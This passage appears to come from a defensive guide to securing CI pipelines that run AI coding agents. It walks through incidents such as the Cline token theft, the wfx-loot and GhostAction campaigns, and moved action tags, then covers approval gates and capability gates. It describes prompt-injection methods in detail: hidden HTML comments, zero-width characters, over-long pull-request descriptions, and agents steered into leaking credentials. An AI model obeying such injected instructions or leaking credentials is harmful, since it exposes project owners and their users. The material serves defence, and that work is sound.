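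Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. After several unsuccessful attempts to reach Cline, he published it on February 9. The company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. An npm management page showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. The only changes were a new version number and an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

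Rizwan and Khan leave some uncertainty about how the token was stolen and which other credentials the attacker had. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that resembled the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had released, but he could not tell whether the attacker had entered through the triage job. Rizwan describes the route as one an attacker could have taken, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method has not been confirmed publicly.

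The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says more definitely that another bug hunter found Khan's proof of concept before Khan announced the flaw, then used it to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database quotes a later statement in which Khan denies carrying out "overt testing on Cline".

On February 10, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Rizwan says Cline had successfully replaced the OpenVSX token the day before, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised release on OpenVSX. The npm claim is consistent with the release a week later, but the OpenVSX claim remains unconfirmed.

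Cline has since removed the AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Willison attributes the attack to the triage and release workflows using the same name for their cached dependencies, but different names would not have been enough to prevent it. Khan points out that a compromised job can choose the names it writes to, even if its workflow file does not use caching. The release job therefore has to avoid every cache that a less trusted job can write to.

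Separate caches would not protect the Anthropic key, which was in the triage job itself. They also would not help if the release job shared a persistent runner with the triage job or ran a program that the triage job had built. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name and publisher, so that nobody can use a stolen nightly token to publish a production release.

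### Stolen accounts and forged checks

A merge gate can check which account approved a change, but not who was using the account. On November 10, 2026, an attacker began using thousands of stolen GitHub accounts to plant a credential-stealing script in other people's projects. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attacker used valid tokens to open pull requests and push commits as any developer would, and did not exploit a bug in GitHub Actions.

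The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) gives figures from the security companies Aikido and SafeDep. The figures cover only public repositories.

| Stage of the campaign | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts | 4,837 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received a test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received malicious commits on their default branch | 8,093 | SafeDep |
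| Repositories in which the script ran | At least 1,806 | Aikido |

Aikido's count later rose to about 1,970 confirmed runs, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*.

The test pull request contained harmless notes and showed the attacker that an account could write to the repository. Where the attack continued, the attacker usually pushed the script directly to the default branch, without waiting for a merge. In 7,309 of the 8,093 repositories, the attacker added the script to an existing workflow. Once the job had started, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the run and its logs, often within a minute. Anyone who looked at the files later would have found nothing wrong, though a run number might be missing from the list of runs.

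Many of these repositories may have had no merge gate. In about five-sixths of the cases, the stolen account owned the repository that received the test pull request. If the owner is the only maintainer, nobody else can approve a change, and a token with enough permissions can also change the branch's rules.

Shared projects were exposed too, because one account often has access to several repositories. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) that the attacker used the project's own bot account to change 28 repositories of WebdriverIO, a browser-testing tool. Sometimes the attacker put a new workflow on a short-lived branch, where the main branch's rules did not apply.

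The script also forged passing results for required checks to satisfy branch protection, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. GitHub lets any account with write access report a status for a commit, so a rule that requires only a result with a certain name may accept a forged one from a stolen account.

In a few projects, the change also triggered an automatic release. One infected version reached Packagist, a registry for PHP packages. Several versions of a Go module also contained the script, but in a workflow file that Go does not run when it builds the software. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the researchers thought these releases might have been unintended. Reverting the commit does not withdraw a version that has already been published.

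It is unclear how often wfx-loot defeated a well-configured merge gate. In most of the other repositories that received a test pull request, the attacker pushed nothing more, or the script did not run because of the repository's settings or the account's permissions. Gates may have stopped the attack in some of these repositories, but the published totals do not count those cases separately. GitHub's hold on suspicious runs evidently did not stop every attack, even in public repositories. One possible reason is that wfx-loot mostly altered existing workflows, while Gheist added new ones.

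Stolen accounts are a common threat. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* repeatedly identifies phishing or the theft of long-lived credentials as the known or likely cause of a compromise. In the wfx-loot campaign, StepSecurity traced 173 test pull requests to tokens issued to a GitHub integration from Fly.io, a hosting company, but found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. On November 12, Fly.io reset all connections between its users' accounts and GitHub, as it announced in *GitHub connections reset* (2026).

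### Making the gate harder to pass

An administrator can prevent the simplest forged results by accepting a required check only from a named source, such as a particular testing service's GitHub App. This is less effective if the named source is GitHub Actions, because a contributor who replaces the test command in the workflow file still gets a result from that source. Requiring a code owner to approve changes to workflow files gives the owner a chance to notice the replacement.

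The branch's rules should also apply to administrators and prevent direct pushes. Then an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account could not push the wfx-loot script directly to the main branch. If the token could change the rules, the attacker could turn them off first. The rules also would not stop a workflow from running on another branch.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but this rule is weaker when an agent is involved, because one person can then control two identities. If a maintainer asks tidecal's agent for a change, the agent is the author and the maintainer may count as an independent reviewer. When GitHub introduced Copilot's coding agent, it prevented the person who requested a change from giving the required approval. Tidecal would need a similar rule for its own agent.

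The company should also leave disabled the GitHub setting that lets workflows approve pull requests. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen account could open a pull request and get a workflow to approve it. Even with that setting disabled, a workflow can approve changes if it holds an employee's token, as in GitHub's runner-image repository in 2023. Requiring two people's approval makes the attack harder, but the wfx-loot attacker had so many accounts that some may have belonged to people on the same project.

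### Code that changes after review

In May 2026, an attacker took control of `actions-cool/issues-helper`, an action that automates work on GitHub issues, and moved every existing version tag to an imposter commit. The Hacker News reports that the commit's code read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to the attacker's server. The attacker also moved 15 tags of a second action from the same publisher. GitHub later disabled access to the repository, but it was still unclear how the attacker had got in.

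The malicious commit was not in the action's normal history, so it had bypassed the publisher's pull request reviews. Projects that used the action had approved a workflow file naming a version they trusted. That file stayed the same, but the version name now pointed to different code. A more careful review would not have helped, because the action was legitimate when the projects adopted it, as StepSecurity notes.

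A required check can itself run malicious code if an action it uses is compromised. In the March 2026 attack on Trivy, the attackers added credential-stealing malware to the scanner and to two actions that projects use to install or run it. Microsoft reports that they used access left over from an earlier incident. A project that scanned every pull request with an affected version would have run the malware before deciding whether to merge.

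Only workflows that referred to `actions-cool/issues-helper` by the full hash of a known good commit were unaffected. Whoever approves the hash must check that the commit belongs to the action's own history, since an imposter commit also has a valid hash. Pinning the hash does not control what the action downloads when it runs, and a project that uses the action has to update the hash to receive security fixes.

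Publishers can set a rule that forbids moving or deleting their tags. Such a rule would have stopped the agent in Isbarov and colleagues' experiment from moving the v1.0.0 tag, unless the agent's credentials could bypass it. An attacker with an administrator's account might still remove the rule.

A pull request can also change between approval and merging. By default, an approval on GitHub can remain valid after someone adds another commit. Suppose a maintainer approves a fix by tidecal's agent and sets it to merge once the tests pass. Before the tests finish, a stranger's issue leads the agent to push another commit to the same branch. If the tests pass on the new version, GitHub can merge code that the maintainer hasn't seen.

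The company can prevent this by cancelling approvals whenever the code changes. It can also require someone other than the person who pushed the latest commit to approve it. Without that requirement, an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account could add code to the agent's pull request and then approve it, because GitHub lists the agent as the author.

Requiring fresh approval after a new commit makes more work for reviewers, even when the commit only corrects a spelling mistake. The approval also covers only the code in the pull request. The build may download a different dependency the next day, and a merge queue may combine the change with others to produce code that no reviewer has read.

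### What a merge gate can guarantee

A well-configured merge gate keeps a change out of the protected branch until an account other than its author's has approved the latest version and the required checks have passed. This guarantee does not show that the agent is safe, and it holds only as long as an attacker cannot control the approving account, forge the checks or change the rules.

Tidecal would benefit from this protection, because an outsider who steers the triage agent would need a maintainer's approval to change the main branch's build script. The outsider could still take the model key and the internal test data from the triage job. If the publishing job loaded dependencies from a shared cache, the outsider might also obtain the publishing token without changing the main branch.

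## Approval by people: what it stops and what it costs

Tidecal's company could keep a malicious issue away from the model key by having an employee read each issue before the triage job starts. But the company introduced the agent to save its employees from handling every issue, and this approval would return some of that work to them.

The company could ask for a person's approval before a job runs, before a change merges, or before a release job receives production credentials.

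| Decision | What the approver usually sees | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| May this job run? | The contribution's files or the issue's text | Nothing, if the approval covers every job that the event would start |
| May this change merge? | The changed lines, test results and other reviewers' comments | Tests and agents have run, possibly with credentials |
| May this release job receive production credentials? | The waiting job and the revision it would publish | The change has usually merged, and earlier jobs may have built it |

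A maintainer deciding whether to approve a run has no test results yet, because the tests are also waiting for approval. The maintainer has to judge whether the job, with the access it has, can safely process the contribution. This is separate from whether the project wants the change, and a maintainer used to judging code quality may forget to consider it.

A release can combine dozens of changes that colleagues approved weeks earlier, and its approver is unlikely to read them all again. The approver can still notice a release that nobody planned. In the Nx compromise, the attacker started the publishing workflow from a branch they had just created. If Nx had kept its npm token in an environment with required reviewers, the job would have waited for a reviewer's approval, and the reviewer could have asked where the branch came from.

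### Who needs permission to run a job

GitHub has long let maintainers approve workflow runs from public forks. GitHub (2021) described such features as helping maintainers against "bad actors". The default setting requires approval only for first-time contributors, so Adnan Khan needed one accepted typo fix to get past it in GitHub's own runner-image repository. A project can instead require approval for every outside contributor, as Nx now does.

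According to GitHub's documentation, `pull_request_target` workflows have traditionally been exempt from this approval because they come from the project's own branch. A maintainer who relies on the approval should therefore check that privileged jobs wait for it, as well as harmless ones. Jobs triggered by an issue need another control, such as the allow list of people and events that GitHub (2026) released in public preview in June.

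A pull request that a job opens with the repository token used to start no further workflows. Since June 11, 2026, it can start them if a user approves (GitHub, 2026). A maintainer at tidecal could therefore let the company's ordinary test workflow run on the agent's fix. But the agent would already have run the same code in its own job, so the approval would protect only what the test workflow can reach.

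A project can also skip the default approval for workflows triggered by the Copilot coding agent's changes. This adds little risk if those workflows hold no secrets and have a read-only token. It is riskier if one of them uses a cloud key to publish a preview of the website, because code that nobody has read could then steal the key.

Approval rules for forks do not stop an attacker with a stolen account, because the attacker does not look like an outsider. In public repositories, this case is covered by a feature GitHub (2026) introduced on July 28, which holds suspicious runs until a collaborator with write access approves them. Projects do not need to enable the hold. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that owners still have to decide who may approve a held run and what that person should check first.

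The approver must be logged in to GitHub's website. Attackers often have only an access token, which lets them push a workflow through GitHub's API but does not let them log in to the site to approve the run. The protection is weaker if the attacker has infected a developer's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, some of the tokens in the Gheist campaign came from infostealers, malware that collects saved credentials. Infostealers can also copy a browser's login session, which might let an attacker approve the run as well.

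### Permission to use production credentials

A secret stored in a deployment environment needs a person's approval only if the environment has required reviewers. Unless the environment has reviewers or accepts only certain branches, any job in the repository that names it can receive its secrets. The Gheist attackers adapted to this, and one of the two versions of their tool could request environment secrets, which are often production credentials. In private repositories, where GitHub does not hold suspicious runs, a required reviewer could have seen the request and refused it. The attackers' branch names, "ci-sync-" followed by six random characters, should have looked odd to anyone expecting a release.

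Cloud access needs the same care when a job gets it through a temporary identity rather than a stored secret. Help Net Security reports that, according to cloud records, some organisations' own workflows ran on Gheist's branches and took on roles in AWS. The cloud provider could not tell that an attacker had created the branches. Release approval protects such roles only if the company configures the cloud provider to reject jobs from outside the protected environment. Otherwise, a job that doesn't name that environment can get the same role without approval.

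The effects of a mistaken approval can last long after the job ends. The script in the wfx-loot campaign of November 2026 changed the rules of an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and it added identities to applications in Azure. Help Net Security warns that replacing every stolen secret does not undo either change. Someone has to find and remove them in each cloud account the job could reach.

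### GhostAction before and after the hold

The GhostAction campaign, which began before GitHub introduced its hold and continued afterwards, is the best evidence that approval to run can work. The attackers used stolen developer accounts to add workflows that looked like security checks but sent the repository's secrets to a server. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, discovered the campaign in September 2025. It found that the attackers had compromised 327 users and stolen 3,325 secrets, including credentials for npm, AWS and the Python package registry PyPI.

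When the attackers returned in August and September 2026, GitHub was already holding suspicious runs, and its approval controls stopped most of the malicious workflows. The table combines GitGuardian's figures for 2025 with its later figures, as Enter.co, a Colombian technology site, reports them.

| Wave | Affected | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 817 repositories | 3,325 stolen |
| August and September 2026 | 772 repositories | 26 stolen, from 13 repositories |
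| October 8 and 9, 2026 | Repositories of about 3,000 users and organisations | 3,174 sought, number stolen unknown |
| October 10 and 12, 2026 | No figure published | None stolen |

In August and September 2026, about 1.7 percent of the affected repositories lost secrets. The attackers took less than a hundredth of what they had taken a year earlier from a similar number of repositories. The hold probably prevented many thefts, but some of the difference may have other causes. In 92 cases, the attackers reused a workflow they had planted in 2025 and changed only the server address. The owners of those repositories may have removed or replaced their secrets after the first theft, even though they left the workflow in place.

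The October wave was much larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that on October 8, two accounts added a workflow file named "security-audit.yml" to hundreds of repositories they could modify. One repository belonged to Uber, and some had been inactive for a decade. The security company Socket found that the workflow had run in affected repositories, although the hold had been in place for more than two months. Socket had seen no resulting malicious packages on PyPI or on the Rust registry crates.io.

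GitHub began to block the October workflow on October 9, and the attackers got no secrets from the waves of October 10 and 12. The timing suggests that GitHub's detection did not recognise the new version at first. Unlike a hold on suspicious runs only, a rule that holds every run from an outsider does not depend on that detection. Holding every run from project members would be impractical because their ordinary pushes start workflows all day.

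A held workflow can also mislead the person who reviews it. The October commits came from the accounts of real collaborators and had messages such as "Add security audit workflow". A maintainer who trusts a colleague might approve such a file without reading it. Contacting the colleague outside GitHub would be a better check than relying on the name on the commit.

Even if the maintainer refuses approval, the file remains in the repository until someone deletes it. By October 5, the owners of only 124 of the 772 repositories had cleaned up. The next month, the wfx-loot attacker inserted a script into GhostAction's leftover workflow files in more than 100 repositories. Aikido believes different people ran the two campaigns. GitGuardian warns several groups share the stolen GitHub credentials, so a project also needs to revoke the credential that let the attacker in.

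The October version searched each repository's full history for keys, including ones developers had deleted from the current files. Holding the workflow for approval cannot protect these keys, because an account that can change a repository can also download its history. The project has to revoke any key that was ever in the code.

### When the approver says yes

Isbarov and colleagues left human approval out of their GitInject experiments because they treat a pipeline that waits for a maintainer as a different kind of service. Every attack they considered fails if the maintainer withholds approval, but once the maintainer grants it, the pipeline is as exposed as it would be without an approval step. They therefore gave no success rate for approval when they compared defences.

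The overall risk depends on both the approver and the agent. Suppose a maintainer mistakenly approves one in five malicious contributions. An attack that always works once the agent starts would then succeed one time in five, and one that works half the time would succeed one time in ten. Approval helps most against attacks that a person can easily recognise. It adds little against an attack that looks normal to the maintainer but reliably steers the agent, as the researchers' false "Scope Restrictions" might.

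Refusing approval also prevents costs that arise even when the model resists the attack. In the attack that filled a pull request's description with as much text as GitHub allows, the owner paid $1.11 in model charges if Claude complied and $0.32 if it refused. Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of machine time. That sum is modest for a company but may not be for a volunteer, and the attacker needs only a free account.

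They also propose an attack but, for legal and ethical reasons, did not test it. Someone could keep sending contributions that contain material the model's provider forbids until the provider suspends the project's key. The agent's reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary fault. A maintainer who refused to start the agent on these contributions would keep the material from reaching the provider.

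Requiring a person's approval makes contributors wait for the agent's help. A maintainer who has to examine a whole contribution for hidden instructions has already done part of the review that the agent was supposed to do. Approval takes less work if the maintainer looks only for signs of danger, such as changes to workflow files, new instruction files and text addressed to an AI. But this quicker check works only if the danger is visible.

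### Text people cannot see or will not finish

In Aonan Guan's attack on Copilot, the person who assigned the issue could not see the instructions in its HTML comment, so their involvement gave no protection.

Some characters are invisible even in the source file. Isbarov and colleagues describe the Rules File Backdoor, an attack published in 2025 that hides instructions in the files that tell coding assistants how to behave. It uses zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and markers that change the display direction of text. A program reads these characters in order, but a reviewer may see a harmless sentence or nothing at all. A simple script can search for them and for HTML comments before anyone is asked to approve the contribution. This is more reliable than telling reviewers to read more carefully.

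An approver may see some instructions without knowing that an agent will obey them. Most maintainers who use Claude will recognise CLAUDE.md. Fewer may know that Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, a format commonly used for settings, or that Claude Code Action supports tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test attacks through these files, but they note that the agents' makers keep adding new ones. A checklist for approvers can therefore be out of date after the agent's next release.

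An attacker can also get past a reviewer by making a contribution too long to read carefully. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, roughly 11,000 English words. A maintainer would need most of an hour to read that, and would still have the rest of the contribution to review. The attacker can put the important sentence near the end, or hide a small malicious change among thousands of lines of reformatted code.

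A project can refuse to approve any change that a person cannot reasonably read. It could ask the contributor to divide the work into smaller pull requests, or run the tests on a machine with no credentials and no access to private data. Both choices inconvenience honest contributors, particularly those with a good reason for a large change. Approving the change unread would avoid that inconvenience, but the approval would provide no protection.

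### Too many requests

Coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* reports an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40 percent of whom said their biggest software security problem was the amount of AI-written code that people still had to check. ArmorCode sells security software, so it benefits if companies worry about this problem. The survey also measured leaders' concerns, not how many dangerous changes their reviewers missed.

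A second survey, by Flux, found that almost half of respondents' organisations ran AI-generated code in production. More than 80 percent had changed how they develop or release software, but the most common change was an update to their AI policies, which does not give reviewers more time.

Help Net Security also cites a study by New Relic, which sells software monitoring tools. In that study, AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical faults at runtime as code written by engineers and reviewed by their peers. This may mean that review is valuable, but the two groups also differed in who wrote the code. The study also concerned faults, which reviewers may find easier or harder to spot than deliberate attacks.

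Some evidence from actual attacks suggests that maintainers overlook warnings. When Aikido examined the harmless test pull requests that wfx-loot's attacker had opened in more than 60,000 repositories, 92 percent were still open. Cybernews quotes the company as saying that most owners had probably not noticed them. However, many of the repositories may have been abandoned, and ignored pull requests do not show that maintainers approve changes hastily.

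Automatic checks can take over some of the reading, leaving reviewers fewer ordinary mistakes to find. Since October 2025, GitHub's coding agent has scanned its own code for vulnerabilities, searched it for exposed secrets and checked new dependencies against a database of known problems. If a check finds something, the agent tries to fix it and reports what it did in the pull request. But a clean report is a poor reason to approve a run or a release, because a scanner may not detect an instruction written in plain English.

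### How many malicious changes get through

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose tidecal has become a large project that receives 200 changes a week, and one change in 2,000 is malicious. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the malicious ones. The expected number that they miss in a year is the number of changes, multiplied by the share that is malicious and by the share of those that reviewers fail to catch:

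200 × 52 × 1/2,000 × 0.10 = 0.52

The project would merge a malicious change about once every two years. Now suppose agents double the number of changes and the same reviewers, with half as much time for each, catch only 70 percent of the malicious ones.

| | 200 a week, 90% caught | 400 a week, 90% caught | 400 a week, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in a year | 10,400 | 20,800 | 20,800 |
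| Malicious changes | 5.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Missed in review | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Run anyway, if jobs start before review | 5.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The project would now merge a malicious change about every four months. Doubling the volume doubles the number missed, and the reviewers' lower catch rate then triples that number. To miss no more than they did originally, reviewers handling 400 changes a week would have to catch 95 percent of the malicious ones, with less time for each change.

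Reviewing 200 changes a week at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If the volume doubles and the company hires no one, its reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each change. They also get little practice in finding attacks. A reviewer who handles 50 changes a week would see a malicious one about every 40 weeks. The reviewer has no security reason to reject any of the others, so approving changes can become a habit.

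The example assumes the share of malicious changes stays the same. If the extra changes all came from employees who asked the agent for help, the number of malicious ones might stay at 5.2 a year. Reviewers who caught 70 percent would then miss about 1.6, still three times as many as at the start. More work from trusted people can therefore make an outsider's attack more likely to succeed.

An attacker can also try again. If reviewers have a 90 percent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 65 percent. Maintainers can reduce this risk by blocking an account after the first attempt and warning one another, but only if they recognise the attempt as an attack rather than poor work.

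A second reviewer would help less than if the two reviewers' errors were independent, because an invisible instruction may deceive both, and each may read less carefully when the other is also responsible. With independent errors, two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of problems would together catch 91 percent.

The last row of the table does not depend on the reviewers. If jobs start before anyone reads the contribution, all five or ten malicious changes run each year, including those a reviewer later rejects. If the company requires approval before each run, and its approvers recognise attacks as well as its reviewers do, only the malicious changes the approvers miss will run. At the higher volume, that is still about three a year, and any one of them could take whatever credentials its job can reach.

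## Limiting what a job can do: capability gates and what remains

Reviewers will sometimes approve a malicious change, but its code can then access only what its job can access. A capability gate is a technical restriction on that access. The term is unrelated to the "capability thresholds" at which AI developers add safeguards for more able models. For example, if an agent has a read-only token, GitHub rejects any push made with it, even if the agent is following instructions in an issue. A prompt that forbids pushing is not a capability gate, because the agent may ignore it.

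Most capability gates follow the rule that no single job should combine untrusted input, valuable credentials or private data, and a way to send data out or change something. To steal a secret, an attacker needs text that steers the agent, a secret the agent can read, and a way to send that secret out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

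### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short texts made this rule widely known. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent three things at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on his idea and on a similar rule for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome.

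| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | The "ability to externally communicate" | "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |
| Advice | Avoid combining all three | Allow at most two in a session, or supervise the agent |

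The main difference is in the third row, where Willison's version covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers an agent that deletes files, merges code or moves a release tag. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

He soon updated *New prompt injection papers* to object that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe", although this pair can do harm without any private data. In the documentation-project attack that Microsoft investigated, for example, the agent needed no secret to write the malicious page. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a task needs, and does not claim that it prevents the less serious effects of prompt injection.

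Meta's example closest to a pipeline is an agent that fixes engineering problems across a company's own systems. The agent must be able to access and change those systems, so Meta would let it read only material from known authors. Tidecal's company cannot do this, because its agent's job is to read issues from strangers. The company must instead remove the agent's access to anything valuable or limit what the agent can send and change.

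Meta applies its rule to a session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context (the text given to the model). In a pipeline, the job is a better unit because files from one session remain on the disk when a new session starts on the same machine. In Novee's attack on Codex, an altered AGENTS.md file carried the attacker's instructions from one stage to the next in this way.

A project could instead try to detect injected text and keep its agent's full access. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He also reports on *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When attackers could adapt to each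 defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The 500 participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. Some newer models resist injection much better, as GitInject found with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but a capability gate protects the project even when the model doesn't resist.

### Smaller tokens and fewer tools

The simplest capability gate is a token with fewer permissions. A job that labels issues needs permission to edit issues, but not to push code or open pull requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take.

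Token permissions are often too broad to limit a job to one issue. A GitHub token that can edit one issue can edit every other issue in the repository. RyotaK's second attack on Claude Code Action used such a token to change an issue after a maintainer had asked Claude for help with it. A project therefore needs a further check on which issue the job may change.

Tool restriction limits which operations the agent may request. An agent that can only read a pull request and post a comment cannot run a shell command to search for credentials. The list of allowed operations has to be short and specific, since even read-only commands can be dangerous. The Gemini workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested allowed five shell commands, all for displaying or searching text. One of them was enough to find a repository token in the runner's temporary folder.

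Restricting an agent's tools also gives less protection than it appears to if another step runs code the agent wrote. Suppose tidecal's agent has no shell but can write files, and a later step runs the tests. A malicious test then runs with all of that step's access. Isbarov and colleagues note that blocking direct execution may not protect against files prepared for later execution.

### Reading in one job and writing in another

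A stronger design splits the work between two jobs. One reads the untrusted text without holding valuable credentials, and the other has write permission but accepts only requests in a fixed form. The best-documented example is GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product that runs agents on GitHub Actions. Users describe a task in a text file, which a compiler turns into a workflow with explicit limits.

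GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the order of the jobs:

1. The first job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has the required role. If not, the remaining jobs do not run.
2. The second job cleans the text of the issue, comment or pull request. It disables mentions of other users, removes links to untrusted sites and turns HTML tags into plain text.
3. The agent works in a container with read-only permissions. When it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that only records the request in a file.
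4. After the agent finishes, a step searches its output for known secret values, masks them and uploads the files.
5. A separate job, without write access, has another AI agent examine the recorded requests and code changes. If this agent reports a threat, the workflow stops.
6. A final group of jobs checks the requests and carries out those that pass. Each job's token has only the permissions for its kind of request.

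The second step would turn a hidden HTML comment like Aonan Guan's into visible text, but it does not remove injected instructions, so the agent could still read them. The fifth step may also fail, because the inspecting agent normally uses the same AI engine as the first agent and reads output that a stranger may have influenced. Separating the permissions of the third step from those of the sixth provides the protection that does not depend on a model's judgement.

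GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the checks in the sixth step. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for offering tools to a model.) The job first checks that each request has the right fields, such as a title and a body for a new issue. It then counts the requests and rejects the batch if the agent has exceeded the limit for any one kind. Next, it removes dangerous content from the text, along with any links to sites that are not on the project's list. It contacts GitHub only after checking that any other repository named in the request is also on a list.

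By default, the job also takes the target from the event that started the workflow, not from the agent. If a stranger opens issue 40, the agent can suggest labels only for issue 40. This would have prevented the flaw in Google's example workflow, where a script checked the labels but used the model's choice of issue without checking it. Wang and colleagues call this pattern Prompt-to-Script. A second job adds little protection if it acts on the first job's output without checking it.

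The writing job must also avoid running the agent's files. GitHub describes an attack in which the agent creates a folder that looks like a copy of another repository and contains altered git settings. Some git settings name programs for git to run, so a writing job that uses the altered settings could run the attacker's code while holding a write token. GitHub's software first checks its own record of repository copies. It reads a setting only when it has to search for a copy, and then it reads just one. A project that builds its own version can avoid the problem by starting from a fresh copy of the main branch and applying the agent's changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove.

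### Keeping the model key from the agent

The reading job still needs a model, and the model's provider requires a key. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that Agentic Workflows keep this key in a separate container. The agent sends its requests to a proxy there, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding them to the provider. Code in the agent's container therefore can't find the key in that container's environment or memory.

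That code can still use the proxy. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to identify who is making a request from inside the agent's container, so a malicious test could send its own prompts to the model at the project's expense. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the proxy uses its own authority for a request that someone else may have written. However, the attacker loses access when the job ends, whereas a stolen key would work until someone revoked it.

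Coding agents also need compilers, test programs and other software on the runner. GitHub gives them read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. It calls this a trade-off between security and utility. The protection depends on hiding every folder that holds a credential, which would be harder on a self-hosted runner, where employees may have left credentials in unexpected places.

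### Limits on outgoing connections

A job's firewall usually allows connections only to a list of permitted domains. In Agentic Workflows, the agent's web traffic must pass through a proxy that refuses connections to any other domain. A workflow's author can add groups of domains to the list, such as those that Python or JavaScript projects need to download packages.

This prevents an agent from sending a key directly to an attacker's server, but Willison points out that data can also leave through an image address or a link that a user clicks. An agent could post a comment containing a link with a stolen key in its address, and the attacker would receive the key when a maintainer clicked the link. The writing job's link filter blocks this route for sites not on the project's list.

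The firewall must permit GitHub, so an agent can still leak credentials there, as Guan showed when Copilot pushed stolen credentials to a pull request. In a public repository, this is often the most convenient route for an attacker, who only has to read the agent's next comment.

### CaMeL and the separation of control from data

Split jobs limit what an agent can do after a stranger has steered it. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposes CaMeL, a design that tries to keep the stranger from choosing the agent's actions. Willison called CaMeL a sign of progress after two and a half years with little movement towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

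CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short piece of code. The second reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. The program runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before it passes a value to a tool.

A tidecal maintainer might ask the agent to label a new issue from a stranger. The first model would write a plan to fetch the issue, have the second model choose from a list of labels, and apply the choice to the same issue. If the issue also contained an instruction to publish the model key, the key would not be published, because the plan has no step for publishing anything and the second model cannot add one. The stranger could still get the wrong label applied, because the second model chooses the label based on the stranger's text.

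The design works better for labelling than for fixing bugs. To fix a bug, an agent has to read the report, look at the code, run a test and decide what to try next. Those decisions depend on untrusted text, so the first model cannot write a complete plan in advance. A project could let the second model propose the code change as a value, but the project would then need a safe place to run that code and someone to review it.

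### Tidecal with separate jobs

The company can keep its agent if it divides the original triage job and removes the office machine from the first stage.

When a stranger opens an issue, a job starts on a hosted runner with a copy of tidecal's public code and a small set of artificial tide data. The agent can read the issue, edit files and run tests. Its token is read-only, and its only outgoing connection is to the model, through a proxy. Its only output is a patch with a short description, which the platform passes to the next job.

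A second job checks the patch with a fixed script. The script rejects any patch that changes workflow files, install scripts, dependency lists or agent instruction files, or that is too long for a person to read. If the patch passes, the job creates one new branch and opens one pull request. The job runs none of the new code. GitHub's permission for creating branches also allows changes to existing ones, so the company still needs to protect its main branch.

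Some bugs appear only with the internal test data. For these, a maintainer reads the patch and then starts a third job on a single-use machine in the office. That machine can read the data but has no general internet access, and the job reports only whether the tests passed.

| Job | What an outsider influences | What it can reach | What it can send or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fix | The issue, and through it the agent | Public code, artificial data, the model through a proxy | A patch and a short description |
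| Open a pull request | The contents of the patch | A token that can write to the repository | One branch and one pull request |
| Test with internal data | Code that a maintainer has read | The internal test data | A pass or a fail |
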